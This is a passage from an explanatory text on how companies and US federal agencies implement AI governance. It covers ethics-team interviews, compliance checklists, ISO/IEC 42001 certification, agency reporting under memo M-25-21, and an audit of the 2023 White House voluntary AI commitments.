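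The same arguments also limited what the staff could ask for. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Fixing problems that affected few users was hard to justify as improving product quality. One interviewee had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team moved to legal compliance, and felt the work now served the company more than its users. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result minimum viable ethics, after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

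The teams could also lose influence quickly, because it depended heavily on support from particular executives. Several interviewees were laid off before or after their interviews. At one company, a senior ethics employee was laid off and a volunteer continued part of the work.

Some interviewees did not want the final say. An applied scientist who was frustrated by compromises made for speed still thought product managers should decide, because they also had to consider cost and usefulness. On this view, a product team can reject an ethics recommendation without ignoring the company's principles. To judge whether it ignored them, one would need to know whether the team weighed the recommendation first.

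### One launch review, step by step

Interviewees in the two studies described enough of the steps in a review to construct a plausible example, though neither study follows a single review from beginning to end. Suppose a team is building a writing assistant on a generative model.

The review starts with an impact assessment. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that their companies required one at the start of development. The product team answers questions about its plans, and if the answers mark the assistant as a "sensitive use", a committee has to review and approve it. Interviewees expected the checklist to alert experts who could then talk to the team, but not to fix much by itself. The assessment has to come early, because once the team has trained the model, the experts can do little except suggest filters and warnings. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said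 that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end.

Next, the ethics staff test the assistant. They need the version that customers will use, but at one company they did not get access to it and had to write programs that collected the product's output from outside. A reviewer who tests a different version can mark this step complete without learning how the product will behave.

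The product team then submits its documents, which include a risk assessment, performance and fairness results, and comparisons with benchmarks. At some companies, senior leaders have read these closely, asked how the team chose its criteria, and pointed out data that looked cherry-picked. But the documents can also have little substance. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Balayn and others in which many developers ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. They then tried to use the metrics they had picked to show that their model was fair.

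The reviewers now sort the problems into those the team must fix before release and those that can wait. Some postponement is unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every problem with a new product. But if a fix is not among the product team's own goals, the team is likely to put it off again at the next release. Some interviewees who worked on generative AI said their companies had known about problems that later dominated the news.

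One company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. When its ethics team joined a high-priority project, an applied scientist on the team was told that the product would ship in three months and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The team could still make improvements in that time, but nothing it found could stop or delay the launch. The completed review file would look much the same as one from a company where reviewers could block a launch.

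Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves updates that exceed the threshold of a bias metric built into its testing platform. A high count would show that the metric seldom affects decisions, though it would not prove that the approvals were wrong, since some may have had good reasons.

Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, applied Bromley and Powell's distinction to earlier research on responsible AI and found that both kinds of decoupling help explain why companies implement it poorly. Launching the writing assistant without the required assessment would be policy-practice decoupling, and completing every step without making the assistant any safer would be means-ends decoupling. Staff are also central to Horneber's account. They can drive implementation as "institutional entrepreneurs",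 who try to establish new ways of working, or inhibit it as "custodians", who maintain existing ones. Kate and Dave fit the first description, while Siva, who saw no need for the fairness team, comes closer to the second. Because Horneber worked from published research, the article helps organize the existing evidence but does not add new companies to it.

### Practice by 2026

Both interview studies describe companies as they were in 2022 and 2023, and practice has become more formal since. In a paper published in August 2026, Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies from between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, developers often discovered bias by accident or after a public complaint, and many had never tested for it. In studies since 2023, more companies have specialist staff, regular procedures for fairness testing and committees that oversee the work. Some employees' performance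 targets now include good documentation. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, including some from 2024 and 2025, reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff said short deadlines limited them to superficial tests, and many feared their reviews were becoming a formality. This counts studies rather than companies, and researchers who recruit from the same few professional networks may hear the same complaints repeatedly. Still, companies have added procedures but given the work little more priority, which fits a shift toward means-ends decoupling.

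Deng and colleagues warn of *symbolic compliance*, in which a company adopts committees, documents or reviews that satisfy regulators without materially changing its practices or the risks. They compare it to what Edelman found in employment law and write that similar dynamics "may already be emerging" in AI, but they did not measure how many companies are affected. Regulation could make the problem worse if it mainly requires paperwork, but it also strengthens ethics staff. Many of the studies found that companies wrote policies and hired people because they expected a law, before anyone enforced it.

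Most of this evidence is what employees told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, while only three studies observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. Ethics staff may exaggerate the obstacles they face or fail to notice when a product manager quietly takes their advice. Some of the researchers are also industry insiders. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and one of the researchers on the 2023 study worked at Google.

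Executives, lawyers and product managers appear in this research much less often than ethics staff, although they make many of the decisions. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) partly fills this gap with interviews of 16 people who had insight into, or control over, how their companies set priorities for responsible AI. They said their companies rarely opposed the work but often neglected it when other interests competed. Publicity, regulation, the company's source of funding and the ease of making a change all affected how much attention the work received. Their account agrees with that of the ethics staff and suggests that neglect is more common than deliberate deception. Bughin's survey of more than 1,000 senior executives, cited by Deng and colleagues, also found that companies struggled to put published guidelines into practice.

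Long-term observation is rarer than single interviews. In *Striving for Responsible AI*, Thuis and Levina (2025) followed a European telecommunications company for three years as it appointed governance officers, set up an ethical council and introduced a shared platform for developing AI. The company regarded the platform as a key part of its governance, but employees often used it in ways that did not match its intended purpose. A single interview early in the study might have recorded only how the company meant the platform to be used.

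The companies that build the most capable models are largely missing from this research. Most of the 161 studies deal with older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative models. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study from the inside.

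## Compliance checklists and management-system certificates

As companies and government agencies add tests, committees and reviews, they use checklists to keep track of them and to give customers and regulators a short answer about whether everything is in place. A checklist breaks a law or standard into separate requirements, and somebody records the status of each. Outsiders often see only a percentage or a certificate, which may not distinguish controls that exist only on paper from controls that are in use.

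### One percentage for controls in different states

In *NYC Local Law 144*, the software vendor KYE Protocol reports that its product covers 67% of New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Its table divides the law into three requirements: an employer that uses a hiring tool must have had it audited for bias in the past 12 months, tell candidates about the tool, and publish a summary of the audit. The table lists the first requirement as "enforced" and the other two as "designed".

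The vendor does not print a formula, but it gives the enforced requirement 100% and each designed one 50%. The average of the three is 67%. Other ways of counting the designed items give very different totals:

| Credit for a designed item | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 33% |
| Half | (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 | 67% |
| Full | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 | 100% |

Every row describes the same product. Half credit for designed controls is a reasonable way for a manager to estimate how much work remains, since design takes effort, but it describes compliance poorly, because an employer who has designed a notice but not sent it has told the candidates nothing. The same formula would give 50% to a product with a hundred designed requirements and no enforced ones.

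The designed items look like scaffolded controls. The vendor names rule files and log events for them, under a heading that refers to the component "that enforces" each requirement. It also publishes each item's status alongside the total, so readers can check the sum. This is one three-row table, and other vendors may count differently.

An average can mislead even when every item has been tested. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) explain how their audit firm, Eticas, grades AI systems. Their example uses published tests of whether GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023, would reveal email addresses from earlier in its input. The model revealed them in none of the trials when testers gave it no example of such a disclosure, in 51% after one example, and in 84% after three. The average, 45%, hides how little effort it took to get around the model's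 protection.

Eticas therefore grades the model by its worst result, an E on a scale from A to E, and notes how widespread the problem is. It also lists leaks between customers, a risk it has no test for yet, and leaves the result blank so that readers can see the gap. Eticas has a commercial interest in its method and keeps most of its scoring thresholds private, but anyone can grade by the worst result. Under that rule, the result for the hiring law would be "designed" instead of 67%.

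### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some organizations hire an outside body to check their compliance checklist. The main standard they can use for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers an organization's AI *management system*, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for managing the AI it develops or uses. The organization must decide which parts of its business the system covers, assess the risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

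The standard's Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings. They include an AI policy, a way for staff to report concerns, impact assessments, data quality checks, testing, event logs and rules for dealing with suppliers. An organization does not have to adopt all of them. It decides which controls its risks call for, checks Annex A to make sure it has not overlooked any, and writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the chosen controls and explains why it included them and left out others. For example, a company that only buys AI tools might leave out some development controls.

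A certification body then reads the documents, interviews staff and examines a sample of records to see whether the organization follows its own system. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. The organization usually pays for the audit, but an auditor who asks for the latest impact assessments and finds none can still refuse the certificate. A certificate is therefore better evidence than self-attestation that the organization has documented the controls listed in its statement of applicability and uses at least those the auditor sampled.

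The certificate is much weaker evidence that the controls work, and it does not certify any particular model as safe, accurate or fair. Suppose a company's procedure requires a bias test before each release. The team runs the test and finds that the model wrongly rejects one group of applicants far more often than another. An authorized manager accepts the risk, records her reasons and releases the model. An auditor could find that everyone followed the procedure, because the standard does not set a maximum error rate. The company may also release its next model months after the auditor's visit.

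Galdon Clavell and colleagues see the same difficulty in the standard's rules on impact assessment and in the European Union's AI Act. Both assume that someone can turn a word like "fairness" into something measurable, but offer little guidance on how. Customers may also be unable to tell from a certificate how well an organization has implemented ISO/IEC 42001, as with the environmental standard ISO 14001.

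A buyer can learn more from a certificate's scope and the statement of applicability than from a certification logo on a company's website. If the certificate covers only the company's Dublin office and a subsidiary elsewhere trained the model, the certificate has little bearing on that model.

### What companies disclose

Few large companies publicly refer to such a standard. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, which the researchers chose mainly for their size and for how much AI could affect their workers. Only 13% said they align their strategy with a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% named the EU's AI Act and 10%, or roughly 40 companies, named an ISO/IEC standard on AI.

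The researchers collected annual reports, policies and web pages and used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to fill in a survey for each company. They told it to enter an answer only where a document clearly supported one. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The results show a steep decline from general plans to specific controls:

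| What the company reported | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A way to trace a system's ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

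One would expect this pattern if many companies had written policies but built few controls. For instance, a company without a register of its models would have trouble showing that its policy covers all of them. Even among the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, only 28.7% also reported a human-oversight policy. The rest did not disclose who, if anyone, can step in when an assessment finds a problem.

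But the study measures what companies disclose, and they disclose some things more readily than others. A board committee is easy to mention in an annual report, while a register of models is an internal tool that few investors ask about. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO similarly note that companies can formalize and communicate board structures more easily than the processes beneath them. Some of the decline in the table may therefore reflect what companies disclose rather than what they do. The figures can also be too high, since a company that reports board oversight may have a board that rarely discusses AI.

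The report found that 72% of companies "do not report conducting any impact assessment". Thomson Reuters wrote in an article about the study that 72% "conduct no AI impact assessments", which the data cannot show, because a company may have assessed every system it uses and published nothing. Someone filling in a compliance checklist makes the opposite mistake if they tick yes only because a policy exists.

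### The American government's rules for its own AI

American federal agencies have to publish information about individual AI systems, which allows a closer comparison of rules and practice. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 3, 2025). The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud.

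The memo requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before deploying a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. While the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harm, train its operators, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision should be able to get a human review and appeal where appropriate, and users and the public should have a way to give feedback. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, though the reviewer can work for the same agency. An official must also sign to accept the risk.

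Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had implemented these practices. They had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. The memo has no provision for extending the deadline, but an agency can continue without some or all of the practices in other ways:

- The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find, in writing, that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year.
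- A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency should still apply the practices where it can.
- An official can determine that a system in one of the listed categories is not high-impact after all. The agency must document this decision and publish a summary of it.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) contains the agency reporting form, which has nine questions about risk management for each deployed high-impact system, seven of them multiple choice. One of the nine is "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" An agency could truthfully answer yes about a system that failed its test, because the form has no field for the result. The answers are self-attestations, and the form does not require supporting evidence.

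### What agencies reported, and what auditors found

The 2025 inventories contained 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, about twice as many as the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Most uses across the government were still in development or pilots, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop, so the seven practices did not yet fully apply to them.

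After the April deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and got mixed results, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had answered all nine questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or returned them to development. The Department of Labor reported that it had met every requirement and had paused or ended any use that fell short. It listed only one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information.

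A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but at least two of the required safeguards were unfinished at the time, according to NASA's own inventory. The monitoring procedures were still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

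Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems. The Department of Energy changed two Microsoft Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a system this way removes all seven requirements at once, and FedScoop found that agencies differed in how carefully they classified their systems.

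In hiring, much can depend on this judgment. The memo presumes that AI used to screen applicants is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI which only supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. An agency that accepts this advice has to decide where support ends. If a program ranks 400 applicants and a manager reads only the first 20 applications, the ranking determined the outcome for the other 380, even though a human made the final choice.

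Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document-search tool. The tool did not need the review anyway, because the department did not classify it as high-impact.

Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to confirm people's identities by photographing them and comparing the photos with a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed out that agencies had known about the deadline well in advance. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department still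 did not meet even the administration's minimal standards for transparency.

Auditors checked some of the answers. In September 2026, the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published a review that included five of its AI uses. One had documents describing how staff had tested it, and the other four had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS managers told the auditors that their staff had checked the data for these uses but had not prioritized documenting or standardizing the checks. If so, staff did more checking than they documented, the opposite of the usual gap. But without records, an auditor can't tell whether a check was as careful as staff remember.

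The IRS also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the deadline for agencies to comply or stop using a system. Five cases are few for an agency with hundreds of AI uses, but Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, also reported that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses of AI by the April deadline. It may simply have used little AI, since officials described the seven projects in its inventory as far from full implementation. However, MeriTalk reported that the agency had published none of the required inventories from 2021 through 2024. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general then concluded that it needed a better way to classify high-impact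 uses and a board to govern AI. The memo had given major agencies 90 days to convene such a board.

An agency can also lose a control after writing it down. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The memo requires suitable human oversight but not a human check of every output, so the remark does not prove a violation. It does suggest that an agency could lose the staff who carry out its oversight policy while leaving the policy unchanged.

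### Whether more governance can mean less control

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, by Victor Frimpong, distinguishes formal governance, such as committees, policies and reports, from an organization's actual ability to change or stop an AI system. It defines governance inversion as the case where the growth of formal governance itself reduces that ability. This is a stronger claim than decoupling theory makes, since in ordinary decoupling the ability stays the same as formal governance grows.

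Frimpong proposes four ways this could happen. Authority becomes scattered among legal, compliance, security and technical departments. The organization adds advisory bodies that cannot veto anything. It relies more on outside vendors, who control systems it is still accountable for. And each extra approval slows its response. Suppose a bank's lending model starts rejecting good applicants. An engineer who could once have switched it off that afternoon might now need agreement from three departments and help from the vendor. Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest where the AI is complex, the organization depends heavily on vendors, and nobody inside has clear authority.

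The article is conceptual and tests none of its six propositions. It draws on older research about bureaucracies and accidents, and on an article by Frimpong and a colleague that found that many AI governance roles are advisory and short of resources. That finding supports the idea that some governance is symbolic, but it does not show that regulation took control away from anyone. To show that, researchers would have to compare the same organization before and after a new rule, for instance by measuring how long it takes to shut down a faulty system.

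Neither the company study nor the federal inventories contain such a comparison. Parts of the federal record suggest the opposite. The Departments of Labor and Veterans Affairs withdrew or paused systems when the rules took effect, and the memo lets only a single official grant waivers and bars that official from delegating the power.

*Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) offers closer evidence from a review of 21 studies of public organizations. Where regulation was strong and organizations had enough capacity, audits led them to act early and supported accountability and fairness. Where responsibilities were fragmented, audits made organizations look more transparent but did not make anyone accountable. Impact assessments improved transparency and privacy during system design, but the gains faded once staff began to put documentation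 ahead of action. Each of these findings rests on three studies or fewer. They suggest that the same checklist can help one organization and be only for show in another, which is a narrower claim than Frimpong's.

### The case for checklists

Without OMB's nine questions, outsiders would probably not have learned that NASA's independent review was unfinished. A form with a separate line for each safeguard makes omissions easier to notice than they would be in a spokesperson's general description. Eticas's empty slot for untested risks serves the same purpose.

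A required item also makes someone responsible for a control, whereas most of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had no required review to rely on. If a launch requires a completed impact assessment and a signature, a reviewer can routinely ask for the test results. The official who signs also has a reason to read them, because her name will be on the file if the system causes harm.

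Finally, auditors need something specific to compare with practice. A promise to use AI responsibly is hard to audit, but the IRS's auditors could ask for test records and count how many of the five uses had them. Regular checks can also improve a system directly. In one case that Gagua and colleagues reviewed, experts validated an employment service's AI every quarter, and the service became fairer.

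These benefits depend on what the checklist records. OMB could keep its nine questions and add the date of the latest test, its result and the name of the person who holds the record. A vendor could report separately how many requirements its product enforces and how many it has only designed. The IRS has told its auditors that it now has standard procedures for checking the data behind its AI, and the next audit can compare the agency's records with those procedures.

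## The 2023 White House commitments

American agencies had to answer nine questions about each high-impact AI system. The technology companies that made safety promises to the White House in 2023 had no similar questions to answer, and the White House set up no way to check whether they kept their promises. Two years later, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani looked for evidence in the companies' own publications. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they reported finding public evidence that the average company had done about half of what it promised.

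### Eight promises and three rounds of signing

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024, after it had launched its Apple Intelligence product. The first two of the eight commitments concern safety, the next two security, and the last four public trust:

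1. Test models by *red-teaming*, in which staff and outside experts deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models, including from insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images.
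6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short, and what people should and should not use them for.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to address major problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens understand the technology.

The commitments were to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" replaced them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but took no action on the commitments.

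The White House set out the commitments in three pages, which left a lot open. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those a new model had to surpass. The September version covered models more powerful than the best one the signing company had already produced. Read literally, both versions excluded every model already on the market.

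Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which quotes him, judged the companies' adherence patchy. At about the same time, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw "some good practices" but thought the companies were nowhere near good governance. These were informed judgments, but nobody had yet checked every company against each promise.

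### Turning the promises into 30 questions

The commitments do not specify what a company must do to keep them. For example, the seventh includes a general promise to protect children, which could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use a chatbot. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using wording from the White House document, and wrote a criterion for meeting each one. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company received a 1 if they found company documents showing that it had met the criterion, and a 0 if the documents were inadequate or they found none.

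One indicator measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To score 1, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Google had made trust and safety reviews part of its pre-launch process, and Inflection had authorized its safety team to block malicious users. Microsoft scored 0 because it had a responsible AI council but no public evidence that it empowered a trust and safety team. The criterion concerns authority, which most of the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues lacked. Still, a company can publicly describe its launch review without revealing whether the reviewers have ever stopped a launch.

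The researchers accepted only what the companies had published themselves by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and documents accompanying a model. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses. After collecting the main documents for each company, they used a script to ask the search service Perplexity what the company had done on each indicator, and reviewed the sources it returned. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Llama 3.3 for Meta.

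Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four researchers discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score for each. Two people who each awarded points to a random half of the pairs would agree about 50% of the time, so the criteria clearly helped. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to vague commitments and uneven documents, and published their reasons for every final score so that others could dispute them.

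### What the companies scored

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, and the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

The overall score is the plain share of indicators met. OpenAI met 25 of 30, which gives 83.3%, and the detailed table awards 256 of the 480 possible points, which gives 53.3%. Public reporting has seven indicators and weight security has three, so public reporting counts more than twice as much. If each commitment counted equally, the average would fall to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google. A reader who worries more about stolen weights than about a missing list of appropriate uses will learn more from the separate scores:

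| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Weight security | 3 | 23% |

For weight security, Wang and colleagues also give a lower average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which the lower figure counts as zero. The detailed table gives Palantir all three points because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. No other company met more than two of the three indicators.

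Points by default also explain much of the high score for watermarking. Eight of the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and the researchers generally gave such companies full marks. The eight companies with such a model still averaged 84%. Default points can noticeably change a company's total. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from commitments that did not apply to it, and without those indicators its score drops from 47% to 30% (7 of 23).

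All 16 companies met the indicator on joining a forum for safety standards because all of them belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by a government agency. Membership alone was enough, so a company could earn this point by complying in form only. The researchers were stricter about whether companies used a forum to share sensitive information on risks, and found evidence of this for only seven.

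The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but this is largely the same finding, because six of the seven July signatories belonged to the forum. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37%. Signing early may therefore matter less than being a large developer with staff to write safety documents.

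These figures don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Unlike King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, the White House audit covers only companies that signed and has no scores from before July 2023. For instance, every company met the indicator on reporting its models' capabilities, but companies have commercial reasons to advertise those anyway.

### One indicator and two kinds of error

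The third commitment includes "establishing a robust insider threat detection program". Such a program looks for employees who may be stealing secrets, for example by flagging an engineer who suddenly copies thousands of files. To score 1, a company had to have such a program for its models or AI services.

Suppose one company has run an insider program for three years and has caught two people copying files. It publishes nothing about the program because it does not want to help future thieves, so it scores 0. A second company has published a security standard that calls for an insider program and has named a manager to lead it. But the manager has not hired anyone and no software examines the access logs, so the program is a scaffolded control. If the scorers accept the published standard as evidence that the program exists, the second company scores 1.

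| | Company describes the program publicly | Company publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Program is working | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| Program is scaffolded | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

In this example, the score depends entirely on what the company publishes and not at all on whether the program works.

The real scores for this indicator may include both errors, though there is not enough public evidence to tell. OpenAI scored 0, and the audit's entry is "No evidence found", beside a reference to a 2024 news article about the company hiring someone to investigate its own employees. In a job advertisement, OpenAI sought an insider risk investigator as "a part of our commitment to the White House". The investigator would analyze unusual activity and "develop, maintain, and enhance" the company's indicators of insider threats, which suggests that some monitoring may already have existed. The 0 follows from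 the rules, because an advertisement shows that a company wants to hire someone, not that it has a working program. But if OpenAI filled the post and the investigator did the job, the score is wrong about the company's practice.

The researchers gave Anthropic a score of 1 because its safety framework "indicates the existence of an insider risk program". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version of the framework that took effect three months after the audit's cut-off, has one sentence on the subject, in an appendix: "An insider risk program should tie access to job roles." The sentence is a formal requirement, because it belongs to a security standard that all the company's models had to meet. Anthropic may well have had an effective program, but the sentence describes what a program should do, and a company could have written it before appointing anyone to run one.

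The researchers tried to separate plans from practice. Meta scored 0 on detecting insider threats because it stated an intention to do so but gave no evidence that it had. Salesforce and Nvidia sell services that detect these threats, but they also scored 0 because neither clearly disclosed that it used them to protect its own AI. Apple lost a point because it said it would label AI-generated images but gave no evidence that it had. These decisions are reasonable, but they mean that a company's wording can decide its score, since a plan phrased as a company standard is more likely to earn the point than one phrased as an intention.

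A company can also publish a good deal about its red-teaming and still score 0. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two with outsiders, but it scored 0 on all three red-teaming indicators because it did not give enough detail about the risks they covered or how it organized them. Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. The scores don't show whether Salesforce tested its systems much more thoroughly than Stability AI or whether its 21 exercises were superficial.

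The audit therefore measures how well a company's public documents support its claim to have kept the commitments. A score of 1 is good evidence that a control is written and sometimes evidence that it is built, but it rarely shows that the control is in use or working. Because some scores are too high and others too low, the share of commitments that companies kept could be higher or lower than 53%.

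### The case for using public documents

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept its promises without leaving public evidence. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security, and may not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government or another company.

The researchers defend their approach partly by arguing that the companies made these promises publicly, to earn public trust, and had spoken in favor of transparency. They also think it is fairer to the companies, since each controls what it publishes and can raise its own score. Relying on what companies publish protects them from rumors and hostile press reports, but it also lets a company raise its score with a well-written page about a control it has not finished building.

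Their strongest argument is that the need for secrecy does not rule out all disclosure about weight security, since at least one company earned each of the three points for it through its own publications. OpenAI, for example, described a service called AccessManager that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Other companies could presumably describe their access controls in similar detail without helping a thief, although this does not prove that they had any to describe.

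Public evidence is also much better for the seven public-reporting indicators than for some others, because publishing the information is the promised act. A company that has not published it has not kept the promise. Two of the five points OpenAI missed were in this group, for not adequately reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses. Secrecy about insider programs cannot explain those zeros. The scoring still involves judgment, since Google received the point for limitations for a short section at the end of a technical report, while OpenAI's longer discussion of safety challenges did not count as comprehensive.

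Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, also need publicity, because most outsiders will not take part in a program they have never heard of. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment. A company has much less reason to hide a bounty than to hide how it monitors its staff, so these low scores are probably closer to actual practice than the low scores for weight security.

### Three recommendations for future commitments

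The researchers first recommend that governments write precise commitments, each with a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. Under the present wording, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, but they noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A clearer commitment would specify whether Meta had to work with such organizations or reduce the amount of abuse.

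The researchers also recommend that governments tailor commitments to particular companies or to their roles in the supply chain. Palantir had signed a promise to protect model weights although it was apparently not a frontier developer. The researchers point out that the White House's 2024 commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent gave different companies different duties.

Finally, they recommend that commitments let the public verify what companies have done. Six months after signing, a company could publish a report explaining how it has met each commitment and what it has changed as a result. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists all its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken, but they do not endorse the company's view that those actions are enough.

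Such reports would mostly correct the first kind of error, in which a company has a control but has not disclosed it. They would do less about scaffolded controls, since companies would write the reports themselves. Several signatories had already published accounts of their progress, some of which the researchers disputed. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, which anyone could read. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers could reject both claims because the weaknesses were visible in the text. Someone would have to look inside a company to find a well-described insider program that nobody runs, which is why outside auditors matter in the White House accord of September 2026.

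### What developers of AI agents disclosed by the end of 2025

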